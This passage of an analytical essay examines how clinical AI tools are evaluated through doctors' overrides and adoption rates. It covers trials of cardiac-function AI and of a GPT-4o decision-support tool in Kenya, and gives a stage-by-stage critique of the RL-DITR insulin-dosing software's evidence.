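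Trials like this appear to be rare. *Blinded, randomized trial of sonographer versus AI cardiac function assessment* (He, Kwan and colleagues, 2023) has a similar design but concerns a measurement rather than a preference. The trial randomly assigned each of 3,495 stored heart scans to either an AI system or a sonographer, the technician who normally takes the scan, for an initial estimate of the percentage of blood the heart pumps out with each beat. A cardiologist then saw the estimate without being told its source and could correct it. Cardiologists changed the AI's estimate by more than 5 percentage points in 16.8% of scans and the sonographer's in 27.2%, a difference of 10.4 points (95% interval 7.7 to 13.2).

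The blinding worked fairly well. Cardiologists guessed the source correctly for 32% of scans and wrongly for 24%, and were unsure about the rest. However, the initial estimates strongly anchored their readings. In the AI group, the final reading differed from the initial estimate by an average of 2.8 points, but from another cardiologist's earlier, independent reading by 6.3. In half of that group's scans, the two cardiologists were more than 5 points apart. The correction rate of 17% therefore greatly understates how often cardiologists would have differed from the AI if they had read the scans afresh. The comparison with sonographers is less affected, because cardiologists could be similarly anchored by the sonographers' estimates.

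The same design would suit insulin dosing. For each patient, the doctor would see a dose proposed by either the software or a colleague, selected at random, without being told which. Researchers would count how often she changed the dose by more than, say, two units.

The best example of a randomised test of an inferred pattern of overrides comes from Alibaba's warehouses, where an algorithm tells packers which box to use for each order and packers sometimes switch to a larger one. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Predicting human discretion to adjust algorithmic prescription*, trained a model to predict these switches and adjusted the algorithm's instructions for those orders in advance. They randomly assigned each order to the adjusted algorithm or the original. Among the orders where the model predicted a switch, packers moved to a larger box 23.8% of the time under the adjusted algorithm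 and 29.5% under the original. The adjusted algorithm also reduced packing time for those orders by 4.5%.

Sun and colleagues attribute the packers' deviations to two causes. Sometimes packers have information the algorithm lacks and find a better solution. At other times they are unable or unwilling to follow a complicated instruction exactly. Packers will override an algorithm less often if it anticipates both kinds of deviation, but it learns how to pack well only from the first kind. When it anticipates the second kind, it may give up a tighter fit that a more patient packer could have achieved. Doctors' overrides have a similar mix of causes, so a falling override rate shows that the advice matches their behaviour more closely, but not that the advice has improved.

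Researchers can test whether overrides help by randomising whether they take effect. Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues did this for 32,000 products in 12 countries, blocking some of the changes that staff wanted to make to an algorithm's prices. They blocked only changes that had been predicted to do badly, so the experiment covers only the overrides that looked worst from the start. A hospital could hardly block a doctor's override of an insulin dose at random, but it could ask a blinded panel to compare the original and changed doses.

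More often, researchers let experts override a system but judge the trial by performance. In *Generative AI in Action*, Ni, Wang and colleagues (2026) randomly gave some of Alibaba's customer-service agents an assistant to measure its effect on service. It diagnosed problems and proposed solutions, which the agents could adopt or modify. None of these trials made willingness to continue its main endpoint. The Shanghai trial asked ten doctors how satisfied they were with the insulin software, and they gave it 4.1 out of 5. It is hard to say whether that is high, because they had no rival system to rate.

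### What reviews and reporting rules say about human use

Medical trials rarely judge AI by its effect on decisions. Han, Acosta and colleagues (2024), in *Randomised controlled trials evaluating artificial intelligence in clinical practice*, reviewed 86 trials published between 2018 and November 2023:

| Primary endpoint | Trials |
|---|---|
| Diagnostic yield or performance | 46 |
| Care management, such as time in a target range | 18 |
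| Patients' behaviour and symptoms | 15 |
| Clinical decision making | 7 |

Even the seven trials in the last row do not necessarily test preferences. One tested whether predictions of cancer patients' risk of death led oncologists to hold more conversations about serious illness, and another tested whether an alert about stroke risk increased prescriptions of blood thinners. Both measured influence on clinicians, because they counted decisions that the researchers hoped to encourage.

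Most of the trials (58 of 86) compared clinicians who had AI with clinicians who did not. Only eight compared AI with clinicians directly. About 63% took place at a single centre, and 43% were in gastroenterology, where most tested software that helps doctors interpret video from inside the gut. The primary endpoint favoured the AI in 81% of trials, but Han and colleagues suspect that publication bias has inflated this share. *Clinical Effectiveness, Safety, and Implementation of Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Insulin Management Systems* reviews randomised trials of insulin software, and the primary endpoints it lists concern blood sugar and safety.

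Reporting guidelines could at least require researchers to publish what users did in a trial. CONSORT-AI, the 2020 extension of the standard rules for reporting randomised trials, asks researchers to state which version of a system they used, what expertise its users needed and how its output contributed to decisions. Researchers can follow it without reporting how often users overrode the system. DECIDE-AI, the guideline by Vasey and colleagues for early live studies, asks for this too, which makes it more useful for checking preferences. Large trials would benefit from the same rule.

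Researchers do not always use existing guidelines. Of the review's 63 trials published since the start of 2021, only 12 cited CONSORT-AI. Many other frameworks do not cover users at all. In *Evaluation Frameworks for Clinical AI*, López Medina (2026) examined 46 of them against ten ethical principles and found that human oversight was covered least often, at 24%.

### AI Consult in sixteen Kenyan clinics

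A large trial at Penda Health in Kenya shows how widely expert approval of a tool, its use and patients' health can diverge. The trial tested AI Consult, the tool that alerts clinicians to possible problems during a visit. In an earlier study of 39,849 visits, clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those without it, according to OpenAI, which worked with Penda on the study. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support* (2025) reports that every clinician with the tool who answered a survey said it had improved the quality of their care.

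*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, by Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, reports a trial that measured whether patients got better. The researchers randomised 103 clinical officers, who hold a three-year diploma and provide much of Kenya's primary care. For 52 of them, the language model GPT-4o read the notes they entered and returned a green, yellow or red signal with advice. The other 51 used the same records system with the tool switched off. The researchers randomised clinicians because one person could not realistically switch between working with and without the tool from patient to patient.

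Some contamination was still possible because clinicians from both groups worked in the same clinics and could discuss cases. A configuration error also briefly gave some of the control group access to the tool. Both problems would tend to make a real effect harder to detect.

The primary endpoint was treatment failure within 14 days, which included unresolved symptoms that brought the patient back, unplanned emergency care and harm from a missed diagnosis. Treatment failure occurred in 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) whose clinicians had the tool and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) whose clinicians did not. After adjustment for differences between clinicians and clinics, the odds ratio was 0.77 in the tool's favour (95% interval 0.55 to 1.08).

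The raw figures slightly favour the control group, while the adjusted ones favour the tool. Adjustment matters because the groups were unevenly spread across the clinics. One clinic supplied 1,088 patients to the AI group and 401 to the control group, and another supplied 90 and 585. If some clinics have more treatment failures than others, the raw comparison partly reflects differences between clinics. But a result that changes direction with adjustment, and whose interval is compatible with no effect, is weak evidence of benefit. The trial was large enough to detect a halving of treatment failures, but not a modest improvement. It also tested a 2025 version of GPT-4o, which is far behind the models of late 2026.

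The evidence on decisions was clearer. Six experienced family physicians reviewed the notes from 2,000 visits. The diagnosis, the treatment plan and the completeness of the notes each had about 1.7 times the odds of a better rating when clinicians had the tool. But clinicians could copy the tool's suggestions into their notes, so some of the improvement may reflect better notes rather than better care.

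The panel also reviewed 1,000 red alerts, which the tool raised when it classified something in the notes as wrong or harmful. The panel considered the advice definitely or mostly safe and appropriate in 92% of cases. The clinical officers followed the advice fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. These rates are not comparable with the 98.9% adoption in Shanghai, because the insulin software made a recommendation for every patient, while a red alert appears only when the tool's assessment conflicts with what the clinician has written.

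The family physicians judged the clinician's response to the alert unjustified in 71.6% of cases. Since clinicians completely ignored the advice in only 23.2%, the family physicians must also have faulted many who followed at least part of it. The tool's advice was evidently closer to what the family physicians wanted than to what the clinical officers did. Software trained to imitate the clinical officers would probably have been overridden less often, but it would also have learned the decisions the family physicians thought were wrong.

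## One insulin-dosing system taken through every stage

RL-DITR is software that recommends insulin doses for hospital patients with type 2 diabetes. A team from Zhongshan Hospital in Shanghai and several universities tested it first on stored records, then with expert reviewers, at the bedside and in a small trial. *Optimized glycemic control of type 2 diabetes with reinforcement learning* (2023) reports all these stages.

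### Trained to copy doctors and to improve on them

The developers used the records of 12,981 patients treated at Zhongshan and its Qingpu branch between 2013 and 2021. They trained a patient model to predict how blood sugar responds to insulin. They then trained a policy to choose doses, using a sum of three terms. The first penalises differences between the policy's dose and the doctor's. The second makes the policy more likely to choose a doctor's recorded dose if the patient's later readings were good. The third does the same for doses that the policy tries out on the patient model.

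The three terms have equal weights, although their influence may differ. Two of them use doses that doctors gave, so some agreement with doctors is built in.

The developers, not the doctors in the records, decided what counts as a good glucose reading. In its usual form, the risk function they chose gives a score of 1 to a reading of about 6.2 mmol/L, 0 to a reading of 10, and −1 to anything below 3.9 or above about 12. Readings of 2.5 and 13 therefore get the same score, which would miss a doctor's strong preference for 13. RL-DITR has no inferred reward function, and it learned about doctors' preferences only by copying their doses.

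The software's disagreements with doctors are hard to interpret. It may depart from a doctor's dose because it copied doctors badly or because its patient model predicted a better result from a different dose. Those predictions were rough, with an average error on the internal test set of 2.13 mmol/L, about a third of the width of the target range (3.9 to 10 mmol/L).

### Recorded doses and a panel's doses

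On held-out records, RL-DITR's doses differed from the doctors' by 1.10 units on average, and by 1.20 on an external test set. A standard formula for long-acting insulin changes the dose in steps of 2 units, so the average difference was about half a step.

Doctors often leave a dose alone, so a model can achieve a low average error by repeating the previous dose. If doctors changed the dose by 2 units on half of the days and otherwise kept it the same, this rule would have an average error of 1.0, compared with RL-DITR's 1.10. The developers compared RL-DITR with other neural networks and with standard dosing formulas, but they do not report a comparison with this rule. He, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes*, examined a dose model from the same line of work and found that a patient's previous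 doses were among the strongest influences on its output. RL-DITR's low error shows that it reproduces ordinary dosing closely, but not how well it predicts the days on which doctors change the dose.

The next stage used 40 Qingpu patients from after the training period. Three specialists agreed on a dose for each of 226 injections, and the developers measured how far other doses were from the panel's:

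| Source of the dose | Average difference from the panel |
|---|---|
| Junior physicians (1–3 years' experience) | 1.46 units |
| Intermediate physicians (4–7 years) | 1.27 units |
| RL-DITR | 1.18 units |
| Senior physicians (8–20 years) | 0.95 units |

The gap between RL-DITR and the intermediate physicians is 0.09 units, no larger than the uncertainty the developers give for RL-DITR's figure (±0.09). The lead over junior physicians is clearer. But RL-DITR's doses and the panel's agreed doses both resemble an average of several doctors' choices, so a single doctor's doses will tend to be further from the panel's even if the doctor's judgement is just as good. Comparing the panel's doses with the average of the five junior physicians' doses would show how much of RL-DITR's lead comes from averaging.

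All 40 patients also came from a hospital that had supplied training data. *A distributional reinforcement learning model for optimal glucose control after cardiac surgery* shows how much this can affect performance. On patients from the internal dataset, the model's hourly doses differed from those of two endocrinologists by 0.90 units, while the treating clinicians' doses differed by 1.97. On an external dataset, the differences were 1.90 and 2.24, so the model lost most of its advantage.

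### A panel from the training hospital

The panel also rated the plans for the Qingpu patients without knowing who had made them. It rated RL-DITR's plans above those of the junior and intermediate physicians for effectiveness, safety and acceptability, and slightly below those of the senior physicians.

The developers then took 40 cases from XuHui, a hospital that had supplied no training records. The panel rated RL-DITR's plans similarly to those of the treating endocrinologists. When asked which plan was better, the experts chose RL-DITR's 64.2% of the time, and 65.8% when they repeated the exercise at least two weeks later.

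These percentages match 77 and 79 votes out of 120, which would be three experts voting on each of 40 cases. The margin of error would be about 9 percentage points if all the votes were independent, but it is wider because three raters judged the same cases. The retest added no raters or cases.

The two similar totals also don't show that the experts were consistent. Experts who picked at random both times, with a 65% chance of choosing RL-DITR, would have produced similar totals while repeating only about 54% of their choices. To measure repeat agreement, the developers would need to report how many individual choices stayed the same.

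The developers conclude that RL-DITR was superior to the human plans, but all three experts came from Zhongshan, one of the two hospitals whose records were used to train RL-DITR. Each had at least 15 years' experience, so they may have prescribed some of the recorded doses or taught the doctors who did. Suppose doctors at Zhongshan raise doses faster than doctors at XuHui. RL-DITR would have learned to do the same, and a Zhongshan panel would tend to prefer RL-DITR's plans to those from XuHui. Blinding wouldn't prevent this, because the panel would still see the doses and respond to them.

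This is the right panel if Zhongshan wants software that doses as its own specialists would. To show that the software's plans are better than those of XuHui's endocrinologists, the developers would need reviewers with no connection to either hospital.

### Forty plans at the bedside

Zhongshan connected RL-DITR to its live records in November 2021. In May 2022, three endocrinologists assessed 40 consecutive plans for 20 patients. At first they considered about 70% acceptable. They assessed plans again after using the software for more than two weeks, and the adoption rate was 77.5%. The developers describe this as an increase of 31.25%, without giving the starting figure in the text.

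Adoption began at 46.25% if the increase is in percentage points, or at about 59% if it is relative. The first reading is more likely because 46.25% is exactly 37 out of 80, which would fit two judgments on each plan, while the relative figure does not give a whole number of adoptions out of 40, 80 or 120. The developers also call the initial rate "relatively low". But they do not mention 80 judgments, and 46.25% does not give a whole number out of 40 or 120, so the first reading is not certain.

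If adoption did begin at 46.25%, the endocrinologists initially considered many plans acceptable but would not have used them, so the 70% acceptance rate was a poor guide to what they wanted to prescribe.

The developers attribute the rise to growing trust, but they describe the second round as "the same review", which suggests that the endocrinologists judged the same 40 plans again. By then the patients had already received treatment. If so, the 77.5% measures what the endocrinologists said they would do, perhaps knowing how the patients had fared, rather than what they prescribed.

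Familiarity with the cases could also have raised adoption. The XuHui comparison is some evidence against this, because the panel's preference barely changed when it judged the same cases twice. But the panel was blinded and answered a different question. The endocrinologists at the bedside knew which plans came from the software and had used it in between.

The endocrinologists may have learned from that experience when the software's advice was reliable, which would be a good reason to adopt more of it. They may also have stopped checking it so carefully. Weeks of seeing its doses may also have shifted their own idea of a normal dose towards the software's, in which case they would agree with it more often even before seeing its recommendation.

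A better second round would have mixed old plans with new ones and included a few that other experts had judged wrong. If the endocrinologists had learned when to rely on the software, they would have adopted more of the sound plans but no more of the wrong ones. If they had stopped checking, they would have adopted more of both. Asking them in both rounds for their own dose before showing them the software's would have shown whether their doses had moved towards it. A comparison group of endocrinologists who had not used the software between rounds would have shown the effect of repetition alone.

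### Sixteen patients and no control group

In the last stage, 16 patients at Zhongshan received doses from RL-DITR for up to five days in the summer and autumn of 2022. Physicians adopted 90.2% of its recommendations. However, accepting the software's dose was the default, as in the randomised insulin trial, and nobody recorded what the physicians would have ordered themselves. The adoption rate is therefore not evidence that adoption had continued to rise after the bedside study.

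The patients' average blood sugar fell from 11.1 mmol/L in the first 24 hours to 8.6 in the last. The trial met its primary endpoint, a change in average blood sugar during treatment. Fudan University's *Insulin Titration System Based on Deep Learning*, the trial's registry entry, confirms that there was only one group.

Blood sugar would probably have fallen under ordinary hospital care too, and the developers' planning supports this. To decide how many patients they needed, they used published studies and data from earlier Zhongshan patients to estimate how much blood sugar falls when clinicians work without the software. They assumed a starting average of 11 mmol/L and a fall of 2.5 mmol/L. The fall with RL-DITR was also 2.5 mmol/L. This is weaker evidence than a control group would give, because the comparison figure is a planning assumption.

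A second comparison also gives no sign that RL-DITR did better than senior physicians would have done. With RL-DITR, patients' time in the target range rose from 61.4% on the first day to 85.5% on the last, a midpoint of 73.5%. In Ying and colleagues' randomised trial of a different insulin program, patients treated by senior physicians averaged 73.6% over five days. The comparison is imprecise because the patients were different and the midpoint is only a rough average.

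The trial's safety results are somewhat reassuring. Time below range stayed low, at 1.2% on the first day and 1.3% on the last, and no patient had a severe low. But with only 16 patients, there would be about a 1 in 20 chance of seeing no severe lows even if each patient had a 17% risk of one.

### What later studies supplied

After these stages, nobody had yet compared RL-DITR's hidden recommendations with what doctors independently ordered for live patients, and nobody had randomised whether doctors saw its advice. Randomising would have shown whether the advice changed doctors' orders or matched what they would have ordered anyway. There was also no control group to show how patients would have done without the system.

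No silent trial of RL-DITR seems to have followed. The hospital had a good opportunity to run one in the six months between connecting the software to live records and starting the bedside review.

He and colleagues supplied part of the evidence on displayed advice. Eight clinicians chose insulin doses for 40 stored cases, first unaided, then after seeing the software's dose, and then after seeing the dose with an explanation:

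| | Average difference from an expert panel | Confidence out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Unaided | 1.14 units | 7.18 |
| Software's dose shown | 1.01 units | 7.79 |
| Dose and explanation shown | 0.89 units | 8.49 |

Seeing the dose alone clearly raised the clinicians' confidence, but its effect on accuracy was not statistically significant. The rise in adoption at the bedside may not mean that the endocrinologists had become better at judging the software's advice, because a recommendation can make doctors surer of a decision without making the decision much better.

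Unlike the earlier bedside stages, the experiment recorded clinicians' unaided choices. But every clinician went through the three conditions in the same order on the same cases, at least a week apart, so practice may explain some of the improvement. The experiment also measured how close clinicians came to the panel's doses rather than how far they moved towards the software's, so the results do not give the weight of advice.

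In a further test on ten cases, the researchers replaced the explanations with false ones. The software's benefit shrank and sometimes reversed, especially for junior clinicians. How doctors respond to a recommended dose therefore depends partly on the explanation beside it, so an adoption rate reflects the whole display, not just the dose.

The trial by Ying and colleagues had a control group, but it tested iNCDSS, an older program from the same department that only copies doctors' doses. The trial ran from October 2021 to September 2022, overlapping with the 16-patient trial and ending a year before the RL-DITR results appeared, so it was not a follow-up to the RL-DITR study.

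No controlled trial of RL-DITR itself appears to have been published. The most informative trial would randomly assign patients to RL-DITR, iNCDSS or physicians alone. Comparing the two programs would suggest whether training software to improve predicted blood sugar, as well as to copy doctors, helps patients.
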